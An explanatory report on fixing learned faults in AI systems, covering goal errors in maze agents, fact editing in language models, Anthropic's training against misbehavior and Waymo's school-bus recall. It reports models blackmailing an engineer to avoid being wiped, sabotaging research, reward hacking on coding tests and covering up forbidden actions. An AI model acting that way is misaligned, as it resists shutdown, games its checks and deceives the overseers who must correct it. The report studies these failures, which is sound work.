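The usual remedy is to vary whatever the agent wrongly relies on. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made a large difference. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to learn to collect it wherever it was.

Two percent isn't always enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three maze games and varied the share of levels that were discriminating tests. In one game, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. In another, the agent earned rewards for opening chests but could learn to hoard keys instead. In both, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were discriminating. In the third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1% was enough.

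They then tried to get more out of rare levels by using regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible result on a level:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ, and the maximum is over all policies π′. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but a lot when the cheese is elsewhere. The training method works roughly like this:

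1. Generate levels and estimate the agent's regret on each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret.
3. Train the agent on those levels and update the estimates.
4. In the more advanced version, also make small changes to the levels and keep the changed ones if their regret is high.

Regret-based training removes some of the guesswork because nobody has to know the mistaken goal in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal on any mixture of the available levels. When 1% of levels in the corner game were discriminating, every regret-based method worked, while ordinary training failed. The advanced version worked in all three games even with one discriminating level in 100,000, but only when a separate algorithm calculated the best possible score for each level. When it estimated that score from the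 agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

The method also needs a way to produce the unusual levels. If the level generator never puts the cheese outside the corner, and the small changes can't move it, training will never expose the mistake.

Varying one cue may also leave another ambiguity in place. In a different maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it could not rely on location. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, which is a mistake if the designers wanted lines. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that their agents usually favored shape over color, so we can't assume that every network will favor the same cue.

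### Retraining an agent that already has a goal

The agents in these experiments had varied levels throughout training, so the results show how to prevent a wrong goal, but a patch has to remove one the agent has already learned. Brown and Young provide some evidence on this harder task. They trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them further on a different object. This produced 108 agents, 12 of which had only the first stage. They tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects to see which object it reached first.

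Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for colors and shapes that the new goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, further training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then black crosses would tend to prefer crosses more strongly and learn relatively little about black.

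Retraining a faulty agent could therefore produce one that does well on the new task but keeps some of its old goal. However, the training mazes in this part of the study contained only the goal object, so the old preference never reduced the agent's reward. Retraining should work better if the new levels include the old target and the agent loses reward by going to it, though these results don't show how much better.

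### Making an agent blind to buzzsaws

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) edited a CoinRun network's weights directly to check whether they had correctly identified the parts that detect certain obstacles. If they had, removing a part should make the agent collide more often with the obstacle that part detects, without otherwise changing how it plays.

They worked on the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which process the image. At each position, this layer produces a list of 32 numbers, one for each of its channels. The researchers looked for combinations of channels that affected the network's estimate of success, and then checked which images activated them most strongly. One combination responded to buzzsaws. If v is the list of numbers that describes this combination, the edit uses the matrix

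P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a list of activations by P removes the part that points along v and leaves the rest. With two channels and v = (1, 0), for instance, P turns (3, 5) into (0, 5). Hilton and colleagues built P into the weights of the next layer, so that layer no longer received the buzzsaw signal.

They tested each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures.

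| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and hardly changed the rate of other failures. The edit for enemies moving left also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

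But the edit only partly blinded the network to buzzsaws. The original network failed far more often when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible than the edited network did when they were visible. Repeating the edit brought the network to only about 50% blindness before its other abilities suffered, so it must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Someone trying to remove a misleading cue would have the same problem, because the network might still detect the cue through a part they hadn't found.

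These edits removed an ability without changing the agent's goal. Both made the agent worse at the game, as intended, and Hilton and colleagues leave open whether editing can improve a network "rather than merely degrading" it. Their method resembles the color-blind patch for the parcel robot, since it removes a cue without specifying what the agent should do instead. The coin was always at the end of the level in their game too, but the edits did not address whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

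Editing also depends on finding parts of the network that a person can interpret. When Hilton and colleagues trained networks on 100 levels, the networks completed 62% to 64% of new levels, and two researchers could interpret few of their features. Networks trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99% of new levels and had many more interpretable features. The ratings were subjective, but they suggest that the lack of variety in training that often causes goal errors may also make a network harder to edit.

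### Steering a mouse through a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that did have a goal error. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to steer a mouse to cheese in mazes where the cheese was always within a 5 × 5 region in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes headed for the corner anyway.

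Mini and colleagues examined 5,239 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three measures of distance predicted whether it would with 82.4% accuracy, and the straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for the length of the path. They conclude that the network had at least two goals and that the maze determined which one it followed.

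About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels seemed to track the cheese. To test this, the researchers replaced the activations in those channels with activations from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carried the cheese's location, along with some other information.

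The researchers could also redirect the mouse by changing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5. This often sent the mouse to the part of the maze that matched the altered activation, even past the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the mouse's usual route to the corner. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step along the path to a target. In 13 × 13 mazes, this mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than either, so the network must have had other ways of locating cheese.

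This is good evidence that people can change an agent's behavior by editing its activations, but the edit doesn't correct the agent's goal. The editor chose the destination by hand. The weights stayed the same, so the mouse would return to its old behavior without the edit.

Another experiment was closer to a correction. Mini and colleagues made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from those in the same maze with cheese. They made a "top-right vector" similarly, by comparing a maze with a version whose reachable top-right point was higher up. They then added or subtracted these vectors as the mouse moved through 100 mazes.

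| Change | Intended correction? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the cheese vector | Yes | No effect on heading for the cheese |
| Subtract the top-right vector | Yes | No reduction in heading for the corner |
| Subtract the cheese vector | No | Much less likely to head for the cheese |
| Add the top-right vector | No | More likely to head for the corner |

The two changes that could have corrected the fault had no effect, and the two that changed the behavior made the fault worse. Perhaps the network already detected the cheese well enough, and the fault lay in how later layers weighed the cheese against the corner. That would explain why removing the cheese signal affected the behavior but strengthening it did not. Whatever the reason, an editor who can shift a behavior in one direction can't necessarily shift it in the other.

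### How researchers edit a fact

There is more evidence from language models, because researchers have developed many ways to edit the facts they contain. Each fact in this work usually has a subject, a relation and an object. For example, a model might complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", and an editor might want it to answer "English" instead. The new answer is false, which makes it easier to tell whether the edit caused it.

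Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, describe the common "locate-then-edit" approach. The editor picks a layer with weights W and records k, the activations that enter it at the last piece of the subject's name. The editor then searches for an output m that makes the model say "English" and calculates a small change Δ such that

(W + Δ)k ≈ m

A second part of the calculation is meant to preserve the layer's output for other text. ROME, one of the best-known methods, edits one fact at a time in this way, and MEMIT extends the method to many facts.

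Researchers usually test an edit in three ways:

- **The edited statement.** Does the model now complete the original sentence with "English"?
- **Paraphrases.** Does it give the same answer when the wording changes?
- **Unrelated facts.** Does it still answer questions about other subjects as before?

The edited statement serves as the test that revealed the fault, and the questions about other subjects check for regressions. Paraphrases are a harder test than the original wording, but they still have the same answer and concern the same person. A model that had only learned to output "English" after "Darrieux" could pass all three tests.

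### Testing the consequences of a fact

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether a model edited to change one fact also draws the conclusions that follow from it. For example, if Lionel Messi moves to a team in another country, his country of residence may change too. They used facts from the database Wikidata to generate questions about logical consequences, two-step connections, other names for the subject, and facts that the edit should leave alone. They counted only edits that had worked on the original statement, and only questions about facts the model had known before the edit.

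Average scores for the editing methods ranged from 38% to 66%. Models were at least 86.8% accurate in every setting when the subject was called by another name, but they did much worse on the consequences of an edit. After ROME edits, GPT-2, an old model, was 26.5% accurate on logical consequences and about 38% accurate on two-step questions.

After the same edits, the model also scored 37.6% on other facts about the subject that should not have changed. It had known these facts before, so the edits appear to have damaged most of them. The usual test would miss this because its questions are about other subjects.

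Cohen and colleagues got better results by leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that." On one set of edits to LLaMA, this method had an average score of 82.5%, compared with 48.7% for ROME. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences when it read the fact. The weight edit changed the answer but did not make the fact as available for the model to reason with.

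Those models are now several years old, but later work has found the same weakness. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) tested both weight edits and facts supplied in the prompt. Both methods usually worked on questions about the fact itself but did substantially worse on questions that required several steps, especially in smaller models. Researchers now also commonly test the consequences of an edited fact. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), for example, evaluates edits on questions that take two, three or four steps.

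### Negation

Liu and colleagues used an even simpler test. After changing Darrieux's mother language to English, they gave the edited models the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models still confidently answered "English." All nine editing methods they tried failed this way on all four datasets.

They then reversed the edit by teaching the model that her mother language is *not* English. The model tended to output "English" after both "is" and "is not." This suggests that the edits mainly linked the name to "English" and depended little on the words between them. Liu and colleagues compare this to a shortcut, and it is much like the parcel robot's reliance on color.

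Unedited language models can also mishandle negation, so this test alone might exaggerate the problem. But Liu and colleagues also asked edited models whether the new statement was true or false, and every editing method did significantly worse on these questions than on those whose answer was the target word. Together, the tests are fairly strong evidence that many successful edits change a word association more than a fact.

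### Letting the model finish its answer

Even the basic success rates can be too high. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a set of questions from three standard question-answering datasets and edited models to correct their wrong answers. They scored each edit with the usual method and with a more realistic one. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7b-chat on the original questions.

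| Method | How it makes the edit | Usual score | Realistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Trains on the new fact | 100% | 61.1% |
| MEND | Uses a second network to choose the weight changes | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| ROME | Changes weights in a chosen layer | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | Extends ROME to several layers and many facts | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| GRACE | Stores the fact in an added module | 98.3% | 1.2% |
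| WISE | Stores the fact in a side memory | 99.8% | 21.6% |

The realistic scores average 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Without GRACE and WISE, the other four methods average about 52%. The scoring was the main cause of the drop, since scores also fell sharply when Yang and colleagues applied the realistic scoring to older test sets.

They identified four differences between the scoring methods:

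- **The prompt.** The usual test repeats the exact prompt from the edit, while real questions often come with instructions or other text.
- **Help with the answer.** The usual test feeds the model the correct earlier words as it answers, so one mistake can't lead to another.
- **The cutoff.** The usual test stops the answer at the length of the correct one and ignores whatever the model would have said next.
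- **Partial credit.** The usual test counts matching words, so a wrong answer can still earn points.

The cutoff made an especially large difference. In a test on Llama-3-8b without added instructions, ROME scored 95.4% when the researchers cut off the answer and 47.8% when the model stopped by itself. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" but then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd." In some of these failures, the model gave the right answer and then rambled, so the lower score doesn't show that the edit failed to change the answer, but a user would still get a bad response.

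Repeated edits caused much more damage. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, FT-M averaged 40.5% on the edited questions and the other five methods averaged about 2.8%. ROME scored 0.1% on each of the three models. The models also got worse on unrelated facts, averaging 21.3% on those questions. When Yang and colleagues made 100 edits with MEMIT in five batches, later batches disrupted earlier ones. A team that patches a network whenever someone reports a problem would need to keep retesting its old patches.

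Another option is to train a model on many documents that treat a fact as true. But in *Believe It or Not* (2025), models trained this way brought up the new fact too often in answers to unrelated questions unless the researchers took precautions, such as putting a special tag at the start of each training document.

### How far a fact resembles a goal

A fact and a goal both affect what a network does in many situations, and an edit to either can work in the case someone checks but fail in others. In both the Darrieux edits and the maze experiments, researchers found a place where a change had a strong effect, but they had not necessarily found everything the network used to produce the behavior.

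But goals are probably harder to edit. A fact like Darrieux's mother language has one correct answer, which the editor can replace. The mouse had at least two goals, and correcting it would have meant changing when it preferred one to the other. Brown and Young found that they could describe their agents' preferences fairly well by giving each object a score. For 89.7% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. If goals generally work like this, an editor has to revise a whole ranking while keeping the parts that were already right.

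The consequences of editing a goal are also harder to list. To test fact edits, Cohen and colleagues could generate thousands of questions from a database and a set of logical rules, but a goal affects every choice an agent makes. The failure rates for fact edits therefore don't show how often goal edits will fail, although they give little reason to trust a goal edit that has passed only a few tests.

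Goals are easier to check in games, where researchers can use a reliable reward to test an agent's behavior on thousands of new levels. This also helps explain why retraining has worked better than direct editing. Changing a few activations requires knowing how the network represents its goal, while retraining with the coin moved only requires knowing where the agent should go.

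## Training away a language model's misbehavior

Companies usually patch a chatbot by training it further. After someone notices bad behavior, people put together examples of what the model should have done, and training adjusts the weights until the model is more likely to respond that way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried several sets of examples on the same fault. Training on cases much like the failing test almost eliminated the bad behavior on that test but didn't improve the results of broader audits. A much smaller set of examples that were less similar to the test improved results on both the test and the audits.

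### Examples as a patch

Training examples are like the edit to the Pong program in that people choose them in response to a failure and then rerun the test that exposed it. But the Pong editor wrote the new rule, while people who supply examples show only some of the behavior they want, and training finds a rule that fits those examples.

Suppose the parcel robot's engineers retrain it on ten thousand lightweight red boxes with office labels, all correctly delivered. The exception patch, the label patch and a rule based on weight would all fit these examples, and the engineers would have no edited line showing which one the robot had learned.

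People might not write the examples themselves. In Anthropic's experiments, researchers decided which kinds of situations to cover and what made a response good, and Claude wrote and revised most of the text.

### The test of fictional dilemmas

Anthropic found the fault in 2025, when it placed models in fictional situations where they could pursue a goal by unethical means. In one, a model whose goal is to serve American interests learns from company emails that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it, with his superiors' approval, and that he is having an affair. The model can blackmail him or let the wipe go ahead. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time.

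*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer account of the same work, describes the team's attempts to train this behavior away. Their main score is the average rate of misbehavior in three dilemmas, which tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

In most of their experiments, the researchers further trained Sonnet 4, the smaller Haiku 4.5, or the base model behind one of them. A base model has been pretrained to continue text from a huge collection of documents, but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Anthropic had pretrained both models before it published the dilemmas, so the pretraining documents could not have mentioned them. The researchers also ran automated audits for a wider range of misbehavior.

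Anthropic traced the fault to a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations with a user. This had worked well enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but in the dilemmas the model acts on its own and uses tools such as email. When Anthropic put a Haiku-sized model through a smaller version of its usual training, misbehavior in the dilemmas decreased only slightly and soon leveled off.

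### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious patch of training on examples that closely resembled the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas with the same structure and kept responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these transcripts reduced the misbehavior rate only from 22% to 15%.

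They then changed how the assistant explained its choice. They generated responses with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and respect established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still resisted, but it was more likely to discuss its values instead of just ignoring the temptation. The table compares these sets with the advice set described below. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

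| Examples used to train Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehavior in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 22% |
| Cases like the test, ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, responses that discuss values | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% is informative because both sets had the same kind of dilemma and the assistant made the same choice in them. A difference in size doesn't seem to explain the drop, since the researchers got similar results when they cut each set to 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements.

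But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this kind of patch is likely to fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem. They add that such training makes the test less useful, because a model can pass the dilemmas and still misbehave elsewhere.

Something similar seems to have happened with a released model. Anthropic trained only two of its products, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on cases like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training examples. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. Still, Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, and that score is better evidence of good behavior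 outside the test for Opus 4.5, which never trained on such cases, than for Haiku 4.5.

### Advice to people with dilemmas

In the advice set, the user faces the dilemma. They could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and they ask Claude what to do. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much to raise the limit on defenses that run without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, saying the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

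These transcripts contain no tools and no threat to Claude, but 3 million tokens of them reduced misbehavior in the dilemmas about as much as 85 million tokens of cases like the test. Kutasov and colleagues describe the resulting rate as zero in their introduction but later report it as about 1%. The model trained on advice also did best in the audits' overall category for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that conflicts with what its developers intended. Kutasov and colleagues give the audit scores only in a chart, so the size of this advantage is hard to state.

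The quality of the responses mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude reread each transcript alongside a relevant section of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the response to match the constitution more closely. When the researchers left out this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than with no extra training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

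### Documents and stories

Another approach was to change what a model expects of an AI before teaching it to be an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on imitation pretraining material written by Claude, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discuss the constitution. They also used stories about AIs that behave well, none specifically about blackmail or the other dilemmas. Then they gave the models brief general chat training.

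Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, reduced it from over 60% to 25%, and adding more was still lowering the rate. These models had much less assistant training than Sonnet 4, and the figures are for blackmail alone, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Even so, this method needed far more text than the advice set and left much of the misbehavior in place.

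Models could also learn to recite the constitution without following it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also tended to do better in the blackmail test, which suggests they had done more than memorize it. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Opus 4.5.

The improvement also survived later training. The researchers ran reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness on four versions of a Haiku-sized model, three of which had learned from documents about the constitution. The versions that started out better behaved stayed ahead. This matters because later stages of training could undo any patch made partway through. But the experiment didn't include reinforcement learning on tasks unrelated to safety.

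### Filling the gap left by chat training

If chat-only safety training caused the fault, adding tools to that training should help. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to their existing safety exercises. They left the users' requests unchanged, and the tools were never useful for answering them. Misbehavior in the dilemmas fell faster during training when these exercises were mixed in, an effect the researchers describe as small but significant.

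The advice set appears to have helped more, although the two experiments had different starting points and training methods. That set too contained only chats, so a lack of examples with tools can't fully explain the original fault. The old training may also have lacked examples of careful reasoning about a conflict between a goal and the rules.

### Why the less similar examples carried over

Kutasov and colleagues' explanation is partly that, when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model treats the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in that story probably would, based on training data that includes plenty of science fiction in which AIs behave badly. In a version of the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. Both this result and the success of the stories fit the explanation. But Sonnet 4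 also misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude, so keeping the model in its usual role was not enough to prevent misbehavior.

They also argue that a model learns more from the reasons for good behavior than from examples of it. The drop from 15% to 3% supports this claim, but the claim doesn't explain the audit results. The 85-million-token set also contained responses that discussed values, yet the model trained on it did worse in the audits than the one trained on advice.

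Two differences between these sets could account for that result. The advice set put a person in the dilemma instead of an AI, and Claude had rewritten its responses to match the constitution, a step that Kutasov and colleagues don't describe for the other set. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the benefit came from using situations less similar to the test and how much came from better responses. Training a model on the test-like dilemmas with responses rewritten in the same way, then auditing it, would help settle this.

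The dilemmas were also not a true held-out test for the advice set. The researchers used the dilemmas to compare many sets of examples, and a test gradually becomes less informative when it is reused this way. They also started building the advice set by giving Claude a summary of the behavior that worried them, which was a model's willingness to take extreme action for its own interests. The audits are better evidence that the patch generalized, but they cover a limited range of failures, as Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge.

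### Training tasks that reward cheating

New examples may not be enough if another part of training keeps encouraging the bad behavior. Models sometimes learn reward hacking, or earning reward through a shortcut, such as making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that models that learned to cheat on Anthropic's coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated tests.

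The symptom can therefore appear far from its cause. Someone who saw such a model frame a colleague might add examples of honest dealings with colleagues but leave the coding tasks rewarding cheating. A repair would have to include those tasks too. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking in tasks that encourage it.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempt at the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce the effect with openly available models. The models regularly learned to cheat, even when instructed not to, but cheating did not consistently lead to wider misbehavior.

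One of their most misaligned models misbehaved far more on some tests than on others. It had learned about the shortcuts from synthetic documents before practicing on coding tasks. Its misbehavior rate was 2.5% on one set of questions and 5.5% on another, but 65% on a test of whether it would frame a colleague. The average over all six tests was only 12.8%. An evaluator who relied on the questions would have seen little misbehavior. Similarly, chat-based safety training had not prevented Claude 4 from misbehaving when it could use tools. Cheating may not have caused all of the misalignment, because a comparison model that had no opportunity to cheat also became slightly more misaligned.

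### Regressions from good examples

Training can also generalize too far. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models trained on good behavior in one context carried it into another where it was inappropriate. The rate of misaligned responses about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. For privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

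Every training example was appropriate in its own context, so a reviewer checking them one by one would have approved them all. The researchers designed these tests around behavior that would be wrong in the new context, so the rates measure how large the damage can be but not how often it happens.

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further training on tasks that were not necessarily harmful often increased misalignment, by amounts that varied across models and kinds of behavior, and sometimes decreased it. An average over many models or behaviors could hide these changes, so the researchers recommend testing each newly trained model on each kind of behavior.

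Further training on harmless examples doesn't necessarily reverse the damage. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a narrowly trained model described an unrelated image as a skydiving scene. An automated judge gave the response a misalignment score of 95. After more training on harmless data, the model gave a judgmental and stereotyped answer that scored 55. This single example shows that a model's response can still be unacceptable after its score improves.

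### Optimizing for several tests at once

Using more varied tests while developing a patch may help to prevent it from becoming too narrow. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, the agents tried to improve a small open model on three to five benchmarks, and the score on each was the share of the possible improvement achieved:

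closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents maximized the geometric mean of these shares, so a patch that helped on only some of the benchmarks scored zero. For example, if a patch closed 80% of the gap on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth, the ordinary average would be 60% but the geometric mean would be zero.

For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods selected for further testing also reduced the target behavior in most open-ended audits. But when the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. This agrees with Kutasov and colleagues' result for cases like the test, and Chen and colleagues found it with different models and faults.

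They also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. For three of those faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to general abilities. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. But it suggests that even an expert's first idea for a patch is unreliable.

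The agents' patches may have caused regressions too. All ten reported methods lowered the models' instruction-following scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They still passed the check for lost abilities because the test was too small to reliably detect drops below about 11 to 13 points.

### How often alignment training generalizes

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment based on experience inside the company, not a measured failure rate.

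It is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, because those results highlight the best of many attempts. Training on ordinary good responses to test-like dilemmas achieved little, as did training on the advice set without its final rewriting. The larger set of test-like cases did not improve the audit results. The advice set shows that a patch can generalize beyond situations like its examples, but it does not show that the next training set will.

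Lindsey was also writing after more serious incidents, in which Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In a report on its models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says that its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. Kutasov and colleagues used different audits, but the failure is a reason to be cautious about their positive result too, because a model can do well in a broad audit and still have a serious fault.

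Anthropic found that one problem behind the incidents, biased reasoning, had become less common in successive models. It suspects that changes in training were responsible and gives some evidence. It has also added tests for the behavior it missed, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without breaking the rules. However, audits may become less reliable because they often depend on reading what a model writes, and Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

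## Waymo's software fix for passing stopped school buses

In November 2025, Waymo updated the software in its driverless taxis because some of them had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Taxis with the update later did the same, and a federal regulator is now examining whether the fix was adequate. The update may still have corrected the fault that Waymo's engineers found, because the incidents seem to have had more than one cause. The public figures don't show how often the taxis met stopped buses before and after the update, so they aren't enough to tell whether it corrected that fault.

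### One update and a year of incidents

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Drivers in Texas must stop and wait until the signals are off, and Georgia has a similar rule. The first widely seen incident took place in Atlanta, Georgia, on September 22, 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, describes it in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A Waymo car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. After a video appeared in the media, NHTSA opened an inquiry on October 17. It thought similar earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

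Waymo gives its own account of the fix in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. In October, its engineers looked into an increase in cases of its vehicles passing stopped school buses, found a fault and wrote a fix. On October 30, a company safety committee decided to release the fix outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17.

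On November 5, the day installation began, Waymo wrote to the Austin Independent School District that software updates were in place. The district's November 20 reply, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one of the five, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when school buses run, and Waymo declined.

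Those five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem, because some or all of the cars may still have had the old software. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the district's videos of the 19 violations end on November 14. Waymo finished installing the update three days later. The district also told Reuters about an incident on December 1, in a story reproduced by the AI Incident Database. That incident is stronger evidence against the fix because every affected car had the update by then.

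On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025). Waymo filed the recall on December 10, covering 3,067 vehicles. A software recall doesn't have to involve bringing cars in. This one formally recorded the update that Waymo had already installed, and added no new code.

The district also lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot in early December for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. The district's transportation director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January, the district's total had reached 24 violations.

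| Period | Violations counted in Austin | Waymo's update |
|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 5, 2025 | 14 | Not yet installed |
| November 5 to 14, 2025 | 5 | On some cars |
| November 17, 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 5 | On all affected cars |

Less public information is available about what happened after that. Waymo said in November 2026 that it had received no citations "since March," which implies that it received at least one in March or shortly before. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA uses such queries to examine whether a recall solved the problem. A query can lead to a demand for another recall, but opening one doesn't mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

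### The fault that Waymo found

Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

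If this account is right, the fault was a regression, because existing features for making way began to cause this behavior only when Waymo changed the predictions. It also looks like a goal error, because the car carried out a sensible maneuver to get out of the way when it should have been waiting for children.

The fix prioritizes waiting over making way when a school bus has its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo doesn't say in its filing whether it also corrected the predictions. If it changed only the priority, the cars may still wrongly predict that they are blocking other vehicles, which could cause trouble in situations the new priority doesn't cover. The release also changed other behavior around school buses, so even a clear improvement couldn't be attributed to this one change.

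Some evidence suggests that this fault did not explain every incident. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations from between September 25 and November 14. Austin alone had counted 19 violations by November 14, and the district had sent Waymo copies, so at least seven are missing from Waymo's 12. Some of those may never have led to a citation, but others may have had a different cause.

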